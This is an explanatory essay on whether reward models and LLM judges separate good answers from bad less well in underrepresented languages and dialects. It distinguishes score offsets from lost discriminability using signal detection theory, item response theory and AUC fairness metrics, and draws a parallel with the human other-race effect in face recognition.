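# Do reward models tell good answers from bad less well in underrepresented languages and cultures?

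## Reward models, judges and the two ways they can fail a language

Developers of AI chatbots use other AI models to grade answers. Some are reward models, which learn from people's choices between answers and give each new answer a numerical score. Others are general language models prompted to act as judges, usually called LLM judges. The word "evaluator" covers both. Most of the data behind evaluators is English and Western, so they could fail other languages and varieties of English in two ways. They might tell good answers from bad less well in Greek, Swahili or Singapore English than in standard American English. Or they might tell them apart just as well, but grade every answer more generously or more harshly.

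One pair of answers shows why these are separate questions. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave the reward model Skywork-LLaMA-8B the loaded question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" with two answers, a better one that challenges the premise and a worse one that accepts it. They tested the pair in English and in Ukrainian, a language with a middling amount of text online. The model scored the better answer higher in both languages. But the worse answer scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so a filter with one cut-off for all languages blocked it in English and let it through in Ukrainian.

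Another reward model in the same experiments, URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, had a different problem. It scored the better answer higher in 97% of English chat pairs but only 56% of Hebrew ones. Random guessing would get 50%.

### How evaluators learn and what they are for

Reward models are trained on preference data. Each item consists of a prompt, an answer that someone chose and an answer that they rejected (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024, *M-REWARDBENCH*). *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA made one such dataset. The team took prompts that people had typed into chatbots and had two different models answer each one. Three to five annotators then said which answer was better and by how much, and justified their choice in a sentence or two. The team discarded pairs on which the annotators disagreed badly.

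A classifier reward model is trained directly on these pairs until it tends to score chosen answers higher than rejected ones. Only the difference between the two scores counts, so adding ten points to every score would not change the training. LMArena (2025), a website that ranks chatbots by visitors' votes, notes that its ratings have the same property, so it has to fix one chatbot's rating to make ratings from different months comparable. The two answers in a training pair are usually in the same language, so nothing in the procedure directly ties the zero point for scores in Ukrainian to the zero point for scores in English.

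An implicit reward model is a chatbot that developers trained directly on the preference pairs, using a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). It has no separate output for a score, but *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how to calculate one. The reward is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability after DPO to its probability before.

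Generative reward models write their verdict as text. The most common kind is an LLM judge, which the developer instructs, perhaps with a rubric, to mark an answer out of five or pick the better of two. A judge needs no training on preference data, so it is the easiest evaluator to use in a language where nobody has collected any. In *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Doğruöz and colleagues (2026) say they think researchers are too quick to use judges in such languages. They found 650 papers that mention LLM judges, 33 of which used them in multilingual or low-resource settings. In those 33, they saw a tendency to overtrust the verdicts.

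Developers and researchers use these scores in several ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a chatbot produces answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A developer can also sample several answers to one prompt and keep the one with the top score. Filters block answers that score below a cut-off. In benchmarking, judges replace human graders. *MR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025), for example, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to compare chatbots' answers in 23 languages. Evaluators also produce preference data. Wang and colleagues point out that two well-known preference sets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, contain GPT-4's choices, whereas earlier sets contained people's. One evaluator's errors can therefore end up in the data used to train the next.

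### An offset and a loss of discriminability

An offset is a constant added to all the scores in one language. If Skywork-LLaMA-8B had also scored the better answer about eight points higher in Ukrainian than in English, as it did the worse one, their order and the gap between their scores would be the same in both languages. Discriminability is how well the scores separate better answers from worse ones within a language. It falls when the scores of good and bad answers overlap more, whatever their average. Signal detection theory, covered later, measures the offset, or leniency, with the criterion and discriminability with d′. An evaluator can have both faults at once. The worse answer's scores in English and Ukrainian are not enough to tell which fault the model has in Ukrainian, because that also depends on how much the better answer's score changed.

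The two faults hurt people differently. If every language has the same cut-off score, a generous offset lets through bad answers in Ukrainian that would be blocked in English, and a harsh offset would block good ones. But the offset has no effect when a chatbot writes eight answers in Ukrainian and shows the one with the highest score, because it shifts all eight scores equally.

Now suppose that scores in Ukrainian averaged the same as in English but ranked answers almost at random, as they did for URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B in Hebrew. The filter might pass its usual share of answers, so an auditor who only counted acceptances would not notice that it was blocking good answers and admitting bad ones. The user with eight samples would get an answer picked almost at random.

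A developer who knows the size of an offset can subtract it, but subtraction cannot make the scores better at separating good answers from bad. If the scores hold little information about which answer is better, that information has to come from better data or a better model.

### Language, dialect and culture

A language's resource level is how much text or training data exists in it. Researchers often estimate it from the language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The cutoff between "high" and "low" is fairly arbitrary. In *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026) set it at 1% but classed Indonesian, at 1.01%, as low because it is closer to Persian (0.88%) than to Spanish (4.47%). Persian and Arabic are both lower-resource in that paper but "High" in the table of languages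 that Zhou and colleagues take from Gureja and colleagues.

English's share of the web probably also understates how heavily the models lean towards English. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which open models each generated 100,000 passages with no prompt, on the assumption that the mix of languages in the output mirrors the mix in the training text. English was far more common in the output than in Common Crawl. The method is indirect, but the few published figures are consistent with the result. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) cites an English share of about 93% of the training text for GPT-3 and 90% for Llama 2, compared with 50 to 60% of web content.

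The benchmark of Gureja and colleagues covers 23 languages, none from sub-Saharan Africa. In results based on it, the lowest-resource languages are ones like Greek and Hebrew, which have far more text than Hausa.

Counts of this kind miss dialects because they record African American English and Singlish (colloquial Singapore English) as English. Kou and colleagues ran dialect detectors over the preference data of two openly documented models. The detectors flagged 0.81% of the prompts for OLMo-2-7B and 0.64% for Tülu-3, but the true shares are probably lower because the detectors flag too many raw user requests. Even British English is in the minority. Nayeem and Rafiei searched preference, reward and safety data for words that differ between British and American usage, and 81% of the 4.7 million matches were American.

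Culture is a separate issue from language. A lawyer in Lagos can ask about bride price in standard English, and a Hindi speaker can ask about a bug in a program, where culture hardly matters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that affirms their faith, and others want a secular one. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide differences within every country, while the English replies of 21 chatbots clustered around secular and self-expressive values. This limits what a reward model can learn, because annotators can't choose a religious reply if the chatbots that supply the candidate answers never write one.

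Translated tests mostly leave culture out. Gureja and colleagues translated an English benchmark and removed items with English-specific concepts that do not translate, so a good score on it is weak evidence that a reward model can judge answers to cultural questions.

### How English the preference data is

Public preference data was almost entirely in English until recently. Of the eight earlier general-purpose sets that Wang and colleagues review, only one, Open Assistant, contains any other language. Newer sets are more multilingual.

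| Preference set | Size | Share outside English | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 169,352 comparisons | 0% | Zhang and colleagues |
| PRISM | 27,172 comparisons | 1% | Zhang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 samples | 19.9% (multilingual subset) | Wang and colleagues |
| LMArena votes, April to July 2025 | about 140,000 conversations | slightly under half | LMArena |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | 66% | Zhang and colleagues |

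Even the datasets with larger non-English shares have limited coverage of languages and cultures. HelpSteer3-Preference covers 13 languages besides English, but Chinese makes up 30.2% of its multilingual part and Indonesian only 2.1%, or about 170 samples. It has no Arabic, Hindi or Swahili. The 66% of Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment that is not in English is in French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. PRISM draws on people in many countries, but *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a competing dataset, describes it as leaning heavily towards Western ones.

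LMArena's votes span more than 100 languages, though most of those must have very few. An earlier release of conversations from the same project, LMSYS-Chat-1M, gives a rough idea of the imbalance. In a sample of 600 conversations reported in *Whose Facts Count?* (2026), 458 (76.3%) were in English, whereas English speakers make up an estimated 25.9% of the world's internet users. Eleven were in Chinese, and Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian had one each. *compar:IA* (2026) puts French at 1.5% of the full set. The paper also describes how the French government responded with its own chatbot-comparison site, which has collected several hundred thousand French prompts and interactions so far.

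Evaluators reflect this history. Of the 17 earlier ones that Anugraha and colleagues tabulate, 13 cover a single language.

Developers often fill the gap by translating. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) sampled 3,000 English items from UltraFeedback and used a GPT-5 model to translate them into Swahili, Bengali and three other languages. GPT-4 made the original choices, so the Swahili set contains no Swahili speaker's preferences. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) warns that even a collection advertised as the work of native speakers can include languages whose data was machine-translated and checked by one person.

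### Why the answer is not obvious

Even with data like this, evaluators may not be worse at telling good answers from bad in underrepresented languages. A reward model starts out as a language model trained on text in many languages, so what it learns from English preferences may carry over. *CroCo* (2026) relies on this. It uses a reward model trained on English preferences to rank a chatbot's answers within other languages, and the average scores and their spread were similar from one language to the next.

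That is encouraging, but a similar spread of scores does not show that the higher scores went to the better answers. And if the chatbots wrote worse answers in the scarcer languages, as is common, equal averages would be a sign of leniency in those languages. Anugraha and colleagues offer more direct support for transfer. They had 20 annotators in 12 languages compare the written reasoning of their new evaluators with that of existing ones. The annotators often preferred the new evaluators' reasoning, including in very scarce languages absent from those evaluators' training data.

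A gap between languages can also come from the test. *Lost in Translation* (2026) reports the accuracy of judges that look at images as well as text, on one benchmark translated by three different systems. The judge Qwen3-VL-32B averaged 68.8% across languages with the best translator, but 64.4% and 58.1% with the weaker two. The ranking of the judges stayed the same with all three, and the paper takes this as a sign that the differences it found between languages are real. This is some reassurance, but it does not show how much of any one language's deficit is due to the translator.

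It can even be unclear how a benchmark was translated. Zhou and colleagues say that professional human translators produced all of Gureja and colleagues' benchmark, but Gureja and colleagues write that they used Google Translate for the general-purpose part and then had people check and filter the output. A translated benchmark also keeps the answers marked correct in the English original, so if Korean speakers would have picked the other answer, an evaluator that agrees with them loses a point.

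## Measuring the ability to tell good from bad separately from leniency

Signal detection theory is a set of methods for measuring how well an observer tells two things apart, separately from how readily the observer says yes. It comes from psychophysics, where an experimenter might play a faint tone on some trials and nothing on others, and ask people after each trial whether they heard a tone. Someone who always says yes catches every tone but also reports tones in silence, so the experimenter needs both kinds of trial to measure the person's hearing.

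The same method works for an evaluator that accepts answers that score above a cut-off. A good answer is like a tone, a bad answer is like silence, and accepting an answer is like saying yes.

### Two curves and a cut-off

Suppose an evaluator scores a thousand good answers and a thousand bad ones in one language. In the simplest version of the theory, each set of scores forms a bell curve, the two curves are equally wide, and the curve for good answers is centered on a higher score. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the two averages divided by the curves' shared standard deviation (their spread). At a d′ of 0, the curves coincide and the scores don't help distinguish good answers from bad ones.

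A tester who sees only which answers passed can still work out d′. The hit rate H is the share of good answers that the evaluator accepts, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of bad answers that it accepts. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z turns a share into a number of standard deviations. If 84% of good answers pass, z(H) is about 1, so the average good answer scores about one standard deviation above the cut-off. If 16% of bad answers pass, z(FA) is about −1, so the average bad answer scores about one standard deviation below it. The averages are about two standard deviations apart, so d′ is about 2. The criterion c is 0 because the cut-off lies halfway between them. It is positive for a strict evaluator and negative for a lenient one.

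Moving the cut-off raises or lowers the hit rate and the false-alarm rate together. Plotting the first against the second at every possible cut-off gives the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The area under this curve (AUC) equals the chance that a randomly chosen good answer outscores a randomly chosen bad one, as Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) explain in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, and it doesn't depend on which cut-off is chosen.

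Real curves may not be equally wide. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three language models on factual questions, using the probability each model gave its own answer as the score. The scores of correct answers varied more than those of wrong ones in all 42 conditions. When the spreads differ, a d′ calculated from one cut-off depends partly on where that cut-off is. The usual replacement, dₐ, divides the gap by a kind of average of the two spreads, but it requires results at several cut-offs and still assumes bell curves. The area under the ROC curve can be measured without assuming bell curves. The paper reports a dₐ of 1.97 for one model, Mistral-7B, which would imply an area of 0.92 if the curves were bell-shaped, but the measured area was 0.71. The two differ partly because some score bins held too few answers, which inflated dₐ.

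### From accuracy on pairs to d′

Most benchmarks for reward models report pairwise accuracy, and this converts to d′ under the same assumptions. Measure scores in standard deviations. The good answer's score minus the bad answer's then averages d′. The variances of two independent scores add up, so this difference has a standard deviation of √2. The evaluator gets the pair right whenever the difference is above zero, which gives:

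pairwise accuracy = Φ(d′/√2), and so d′ = √2 · z(accuracy)

Φ, the inverse of z, converts standard deviations back into a share. URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B's 97% on English chat pairs corresponds to a d′ of about 2.7, and its 56% in Hebrew to about 0.2. Percentages near 100% understate differences. A fall from 97% to 92% lowers d′ by 0.67, while a fall from 60% to 55% lowers it by only 0.18.

A language offset cancels out of pairwise accuracy, as does anything else the two answers share, such as an easy prompt. This makes the d′ from pairs higher than the d′ that matters for a filter, which applies one cut-off to answers to many different prompts.

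The d′ for a filter could be much lower than the d′ from pairs. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored answers to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, and differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in its scores. If they accounted for three quarters of the variance among good answers and also among bad ones, the d′ for a filter would be half the d′ from pairs.

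Landesberg also shows how much a judge's measured accuracy depends on how ties are counted. The judge could give any mark from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 of them, and two answers to the same prompt tied about two thirds of the time. It agreed with the reference labels on 67.6% of the pairs it did not tie (equivalent to a d′ of 0.65), but on only 55.2% over all pairs if each tie counts as half right (a d′ of 0.18). If the tester drops ties, a judge that ties more often in Swahili than in English could look equally good in both.

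A judge that reads both answers at once can also favour whichever comes first. A judge with a d′ of 2.5 should be 96% accurate, but if it leans towards the first answer by 1.5 standard deviations, its accuracy would be 88% when the better answer comes first half the time. A stronger lean in one language could be mistaken for a loss of discriminability unless the tester shows each pair in both orders and allows for the lean. Reward models that score each answer separately do not have this problem.

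### Two languages that let through the same share of bad answers

A hypothetical evaluator has a d′ of 2.5 in English. In every language, it uses the same cut-off, halfway between its average English scores for good and bad answers. In language A, it scores every answer half a standard deviation higher than in English, so d′ stays at 2.5. In language B, it scores good answers half a standard deviation lower than in English and bad answers half a standard deviation higher, so d′ falls to 1.5.

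| | English | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Criterion c | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Good answers accepted | 89.4% | 96.0% | 77.3% |
| Bad answers accepted | 10.6% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| Pairwise accuracy | 96% | 96% | 86% |

A safety team that tested only harmful answers would see 22.7% get through in both languages, instead of 10.6%, and could easily conclude that the evaluator is lenient in both. Testing good answers as well, or comparing pairs, would show that the evaluator is lenient only in language A.

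Raising the cut-off by half a standard deviation in A restores the English rates exactly. The same increase in B also lowers the share of bad answers accepted to 10.6%, but the evaluator then accepts only 60% of the good ones.

Comparisons like this require similar test items in both languages. If the bad answers in the Greek test are subtly wrong and those in the English test are nonsense, d′ will be lower in Greek even if the evaluator is equally capable in both languages. Dong and colleagues point out that the criterion, c, also depends on the mix of examples in a benchmark, so its values on different benchmarks are not comparable. Parallel items largely solve this problem if the translation preserves the difference in quality between good and bad answers.

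### Why training does not correct an offset

Classifier reward models usually learn through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for inferring scores from comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. The model sets the probability that people prefer the chosen answer to the rejected one at

P = σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = ½. The training loss for the pair is −log P, and training adjusts the reward model to make the average loss small.

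Now add an offset b to every score in the language of the prompt. The difference becomes

[r(x, chosen) + b] − [r(x, rejected) + b] = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)

and b drops out. The slope of the loss with respect to b is therefore zero, and training has no reason to change b in either direction. This does not explain why an offset arises in the first place. It could come from the language model that the developer started with, or appear as a side effect of learning from English pairs.

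The loss penalises a reward model for failing to tell good answers from bad. A pair's loss is 0.69 when both answers get the same score and 0.13 when the chosen answer scores two points higher. But the loss is averaged over all the training pairs, so a rare language has little effect on it. Only about 170 samples in HelpSteer3-Preference, or 0.4%, are Indonesian. A reward model could rank Indonesian answers at random without raising its average loss by much.

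A pair with one answer in English and one in Ukrainian would put scores in the two languages on the same scale, because the offset would no longer cancel. A developer could also penalize average scores far from zero in any language, although this would hide real differences if the answers in one language were worse. Implicit reward models are partly protected, because an answer's reward depends on its probability and probabilities must add up to one. Training therefore cannot raise the reward of every answer to a Ukrainian prompt at once, though it can still shift the rewards of the answers that a tester compares.

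None of this applies to an LLM judge that a developer only prompts. Such judges can have large offsets too, but for other reasons.

### A narrower gap can leave d′ unchanged

Suppose an evaluator gives good answers in English an average of 4.5 out of 5 and bad ones 1.5, with a spread of 1. In another language the averages are 3.5 and 2.5, with a spread of 0.33. The evaluator's d′ is 3 in both languages, so it would get 98% of pairs right in both. But because the gap between the averages is three points in English and only one in the other language, a chart of the averages would suggest that the evaluator barely tells the answers apart in the second. A study that reports only average scores for good and bad answers therefore can't show that discriminability fell.

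Compression still does harm if the languages share a cut-off. With a cut-off of 4, the evaluator would accept 69% of the good answers in English and about 7% in the other language. To fix this, the developer has to stretch the scores as well as shift them by a constant. Compression can also destroy information when a judge gives only whole marks, because answers that would have received 3.4 and 2.6 both get a 3.

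### The same distinction in educational testing

Item response theory, which test designers use to analyse exam questions, has two parameters that closely match d′ and the criterion. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) sets out the main versions. In the two-parameter model, someone of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability σ(a(θ − b)). The difficulty b is the ability at which this probability is one half, and the discrimination a determines how steeply it rises around that point.

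For an evaluator, let θ be the quality of an answer and let the formula give the probability that the evaluator accepts it. Then b measures how strict the evaluator is, and a measures its discriminability, or how well it tells good answers from bad ones.

In testing, a question shows differential item functioning when people of equal ability in two groups have different chances of getting it right. It is uniform if only the question's difficulty (b) differs between the groups, and non-uniform if its discrimination (a) differs. An evaluator that shifts all scores in one language by the same amount has the uniform kind, and one that separates good answers from bad less sharply in that language has the non-uniform kind.

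The match between b and c is only approximate. Dong and colleagues fitted curves of this sort to language models' yes-or-no decisions and found that the crossing point tracked c divided by d′, not c alone. A strict evaluator whose discriminability fell would therefore seem stricter on this measure even if its c stayed the same.

Dhar and colleagues fitted these models to the answers of about 100 language models on two translated benchmarks. On one, a set of school maths problems in 11 languages, the questions kept roughly the same order of difficulty across languages (agreement of 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1), but agreement on discrimination was only 0.19. After they allowed for some languages being harder overall, 48.3% of the maths questions they tested were still significantly easier or harder than in English. Swahili and Telugu had the highest share, at 63%.

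This evidence comes from models answering test questions, not judging answers, so it does not show that evaluators are worse at telling good answers from bad in Swahili. It does make it risky to assume that a translated pair is as hard to judge as the original. The formal test also covered only difficulty, because discrimination was too unstable to provide a set of unchanged questions for comparison.

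Researchers who study human examiners often use a related method, the many-facet Rasch model. Its standard version gives each rater a severity parameter but no discrimination parameter. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that this version treats all raters as equally consistent, and that generalized versions relax this assumption. A study of judges that used the standard version could report an offset in Greek, but its main estimates would not show a loss of discriminability.

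*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses the standard version. Nine language models rated almost 6,000 social media comments for hatefulness, and the analysis added a term for the group that each comment targeted. Of the 126 combinations of model and target group, 82 had a significant shift in severity. All nine models were more likely than expected to rate comments about Muslims as hateful, and most were less likely than expected to rate comments about gay people that way. The data is largely in English, and these shifts don't show whether the models were also worse at separating hateful comments from harmless ones for some of the groups.

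### Comparisons within and between groups

Fairness researchers face the same problem with classifiers that score people or their comments. Borkan and colleagues split the area under the ROC curve into three parts. One compares a group's good items with its own bad items. Another compares the group's bad items with everyone else's good ones, and the third compares its good items with everyone else's bad ones.

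In the example above, the areas within each language are 0.96 for A and 0.86 for B, the same as their pairwise accuracies. Comparing bad answers in each language with good English ones gives 0.92 for both, because the bad answers have the same scores in A and B. Comparing good answers in each language with bad English ones gives 0.98 for A and 0.92 for B.

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, measure unfairness by the difference between the two cross-group areas, which they call the xAUC disparity. They found that it revealed disparities that comparisons within groups had missed. It can also miss differences that those comparisons would show. The xAUC disparity is 6 points for language A and zero for language B, because B's good answers lose as much as its bad answers gain. An auditor who used only this measure would not see that the evaluator is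 worse at telling good answers from bad in language B.

Borkan and colleagues applied their measures to Perspective API, a tool that scores comments for toxicity. On 77,000 artificial sentences, an early version separated toxic from harmless sentences containing the word "homosexual" almost perfectly, with an area of 0.98. But when they compared harmless sentences containing that word with toxic sentences in general, the area was 0.43, so the harmless sentences more often got the higher toxicity score. The error was close to a pure offset. A later version raised the second area to 0.91.

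The early version did worse on real comments. Its scores for toxic and harmless comments overlapped almost completely when the comments were short and mentioned homosexuality. The test on simple sentences had revealed the offset but not this trouble telling toxic comments from harmless ones, probably because the sentences were too easy. A benchmark of obvious errors could likewise make an evaluator seem better at telling good from bad in an underrepresented language than it is.

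### What studies of language models and judges found in 2026

No study seems to have reported d′ and a criterion for reward models separately for each language. Several studies have applied these measures to language models in other ways, and their results give some evidence of how separate the two faults are in practice.

Dong and colleagues asked language models whether some action, such as using a tool, was warranted. On one benchmark, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same accuracy, 65% and 64%, but gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it in most cases, including many where it should not have. They could shift a model's criterion, meaning how readily it chose to act, by adjusting its internal activations. When they trained four models to copy their own adjusted versions, the criterion moved without a significant change in sensitivity,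 the ability to tell when the action was warranted. Training on correct answers raised sensitivity and also moved the criterion. This supports the idea that an offset in the criterion is easier to correct than poor sensitivity, though the models were deciding whether to act, not grading answers.

Leniency and the ability to tell good from bad are not always so easy to separate. Cacioli found that raising a model's temperature, which makes its output more random, changed both the criterion and the area under the ROC curve, though he had expected it to shift only the criterion.

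The clearest evidence on judges comes from *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), in which 12 LLM judges marked 977 Portuguese essays on a 1,000-point scale. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human marks, and the harshest averaged 189 points below them. Yet the judges' correlations with the human marks all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation ignores any constant that a judge adds or subtracts, so a developer who chose a judge by correlation alone would not see the 219-point difference between these two judges' average marks.

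Sunkavalli also tested whether subtracting the offset was enough. With a pass mark of 600, one harsh judge failed 56% of all essays when the human marks would have passed them. Correcting its average with 100 human-marked essays cut this to 10%, but the judge then wrongly passed another 16%, so about a quarter of the essays were still misclassified. The correction may not last when the model is updated, because moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average mark by 133 points.

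The judges' marks for the Portuguese essays also looked heavily compressed. They were 62 points above the human marks for the fifth of essays that humans marked lowest, and 216 points below for the fifth marked highest. But errors in the human marks would produce some of this pattern even if the judges were perfect, because the lowest-marked essays include some that the human markers underrated. On four sets of English essays, each with two human raters, Sunkavalli sorted the essays by one rater's marks and compared the judges with the other rater. The compression remained in two sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the last.

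The study covers two languages but can't isolate an effect of language, because the Portuguese and English essays also differed in their topics, marking scales and human markers. Using a different type of rubric on the Portuguese essays, with nothing else altered, changed some judges' severity about as much as switching to the English essays did.

Some psychometric statistics are easy to misread as measures of how good a judge is. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu had built the answers to include or omit each point, so the correct verdicts were known. KR-20, a common reliability coefficient, was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts, 4.7% of which were wrong, and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts. A perfect judge would therefore have scored almost the same as Claude Haiku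 4.5.

The coefficient depends heavily on how much the answers differ in quality. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, Zhu raised it from 0.01 to 0.68 by making the answers more varied. So if chatbots write uniformly weak answers in Hausa and a mixture of good and weak ones in English, the coefficient will be lower in Hausa even if the judge is equally accurate in both.

In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) fit a model with a discrimination parameter for each wording of the judge's prompt, and they treat a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that the language model is unsuitable as a judge. Zhu objects that this reliability figure also depends on the spread of the answers. The objection seems right, and it would be stronger if someone used the same threshold to approve judges for some languages and reject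 them for others.

Zhu recommends reporting false-accept and false-reject rates against known correct verdicts. As a judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of absent points and rejected 0.1% of present ones. The formulas above give a d′ of about 4.3 and a criterion of about −0.9, so the judge was accurate but lenient. The d′ is imprecise because z changes quickly when a rate is as close to zero as 0.1%.

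Correct verdicts are hard to get in languages with few human labels, which makes methods that don't need labels attractive. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimate each judge's discrimination from the panel's verdicts alone, with a separate term for any lean towards one of the two candidate answers. But this discrimination measures how strongly a judge follows the panel's consensus, which may be wrong. If all the judges learned mostly from English and make the same mistakes in Yoruba, each could have high discrimination there while preferring the worse answers.

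## Face recognition in people and in algorithms

People are worse at recognising faces from racial groups they have seen less of. Psychologists call this the other-race effect, and it is the best-studied example of how a lack of exposure can lower discriminability. They have measured it with d′ and the criterion for decades, using questions with a definite right answer.

In the usual experiment, a participant studies a series of faces, then sees them again mixed with new ones and says which ones they studied. Recognizing a studied face is a hit, and mistaking a new face for a studied one is a false alarm.

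### What the meta-analyses found

Meissner and Brigham (2001), in *Thirty Years of Investigating the Own-Race Bias in Memory for Faces*, combined 39 articles with nearly 5,000 participants.

| Measure | Own-race faces compared with other-race faces | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | More | 0.24 |
| False alarms | Fewer | −0.39 |
| Discriminability | Higher | 0.82 |
| Criterion | Stricter | 0.30 |

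The effect sizes are in standard deviations of the participants' results, so 0.82 does not mean that d′ differed by 0.82. Participants missed more of the other-race faces they had seen and wrongly recognised more of those they had not. An offset alone would have moved hits and false alarms in the same direction. Participants were also somewhat readier to say they had seen an other-race face before, but the race of the face accounted for only 1% of the variability in this criterion, compared with 15% of the variability in discriminability.

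The figure for the criterion is the least reliable of the four. Only six studies had reported a criterion, so Meissner and Brigham calculated it from each study's average hit and false-alarm rates. Results varied between studies by far more than chance would explain. The effect on discriminability was 1.35 in studies from the 1970s and 0.64 in the 1990s, so 0.82 is an average of quite different results. The effect was larger when participants had less time to study each face, one of the few differences between studies that remained in a more cautious analysis.

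Later work also finds that people recognize faces of their own race better. *Three‐level meta‐analysis of the other‐race bias in facial identification* (Lee and Penrod, 2022) covered 159 articles published up to 2021. It found moderate effects, with more hits, fewer false alarms, higher discriminability and a stricter criterion for own-race faces. Töredi, Mansour and colleagues, in *The Impact of Minority Status on the Cross-Race Effect*, report that the meta-analysis included almost 25,000 participants and describe the effect as similar in size to the one found in 2001. The effect may be smaller among adolescents. *How is race perceived during adolescence?* (2024) combined 16 studies of people aged about 10 to 22 and found an effect size of 0.24.

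### How a loss of discriminability can look like leniency

In *Recognizing Emily and Latisha* (2018), 432 participants had a lower d′ for Black faces than for white ones. Much of the difference came from false alarms, which had an effect size of 0.68, compared with 0.13 for hits.

Meissner and Brigham doubt that people apply a looser standard to other-race faces. They point to a model of memory in which the measured criterion changes even though the cut-off stays fixed. Suppose old other-race faces feel 0.2 standard deviations less familiar than old own-race faces, while new other-race faces feel 0.4 more familiar than new own-race faces. Then d′ is 0.6 lower for other-race faces. The midpoint between old and new faces is also 0.1 higher, so the same cut-off is 0.1 lower relative to it, and the person appears slightly more lenient.

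This could happen in an evaluator too. If a reward model cannot spot mistakes in Swahili, bad answers will score higher on average than they would in English, while good answers will score the same. An auditor would then measure both a lower d′ and a more lenient criterion, although both result from the missed mistakes.

### Some individual experiments

People can be only slightly worse at recognising faces of another race. *Two Factors in Face Recognition* (Zhou, Burton and Jenkins, 2021) tested Black and white students in the UK on photographs of celebrities and strangers of both races. Average d′ was 2.66 for own-race faces and 2.40 for other-race faces. An evaluator with those values would get about 97% and 95.5% of pairs right, a far smaller drop than URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B's from English to Hebrew.

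Knowing the person mattered much more than sharing their race. Average d′ was 3.00 for faces that participants already knew and 2.06 for strangers. The gap between races was about the same for known faces (0.26) and strangers (0.27). Participants also overestimated the effect of race on other people. They guessed that 79% of people of the same race as a face and 65% of people of a different race would answer correctly, but the real figures were 88% and 84%.

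The criterion did not differ by race in this experiment, perhaps because participants saw the same photograph of each person both times and could remember the picture rather than the face. In Meissner and Brigham's data, the effect on the criterion was 0.14 in studies that reused photographs and 0.53 in studies that changed them, although their more cautious analysis did not confirm this difference.

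Papesh, Cash and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting missing or wanted people*, did change the photographs and found both effects. Their 77 participants, 60 of whom were white, judged whether faces pointed left or right. Two thirds of them also watched for a "missing" man. Those looking for a white man spotted him 89% of the time, and those looking for an Indian man 53%. In a surprise memory test on the other faces, participants were worse at telling Indian faces they had seen from new ones, and more willing to say they had seen an Indian face before. But the researchers used computer-generated faces and had no comparison group of Indian participants, so the Indian faces may have looked more alike than the white ones.

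The effect is not the same for every unfamiliar group. In *Differences in Looking at Own- and Other-Race Faces Are Subtle and Analysis-Dependent*, Arizpe, Kravitz and colleagues (2016) tested 30 white people from the Washington area. They recognised Chinese faces less well than white ones, but showed no such deficit for African American faces. Exposure could explain this, since Washington has a large Black population. But the photographs of each group came from different databases, and some sets may have been harder than others. A reward model's average accuracy over all "low-resource" languages could hide similar differences.

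The best way to allow for one set of faces being harder is to test both groups on both sets. *Covariation in the recognition of own-race and other-race faces* (Wang, Laming and Andrews, 2022) reports such a test, in which 70 Asian and 70 white participants judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The average results imply a d′ of about 1.1 for Asian participants and 0.5 for white participants on Asian faces, and about 1.2 and 1.4 respectively on white faces. Both groups said "same" about equally often for both sets of faces, so there was little sign of a difference in the criterion.

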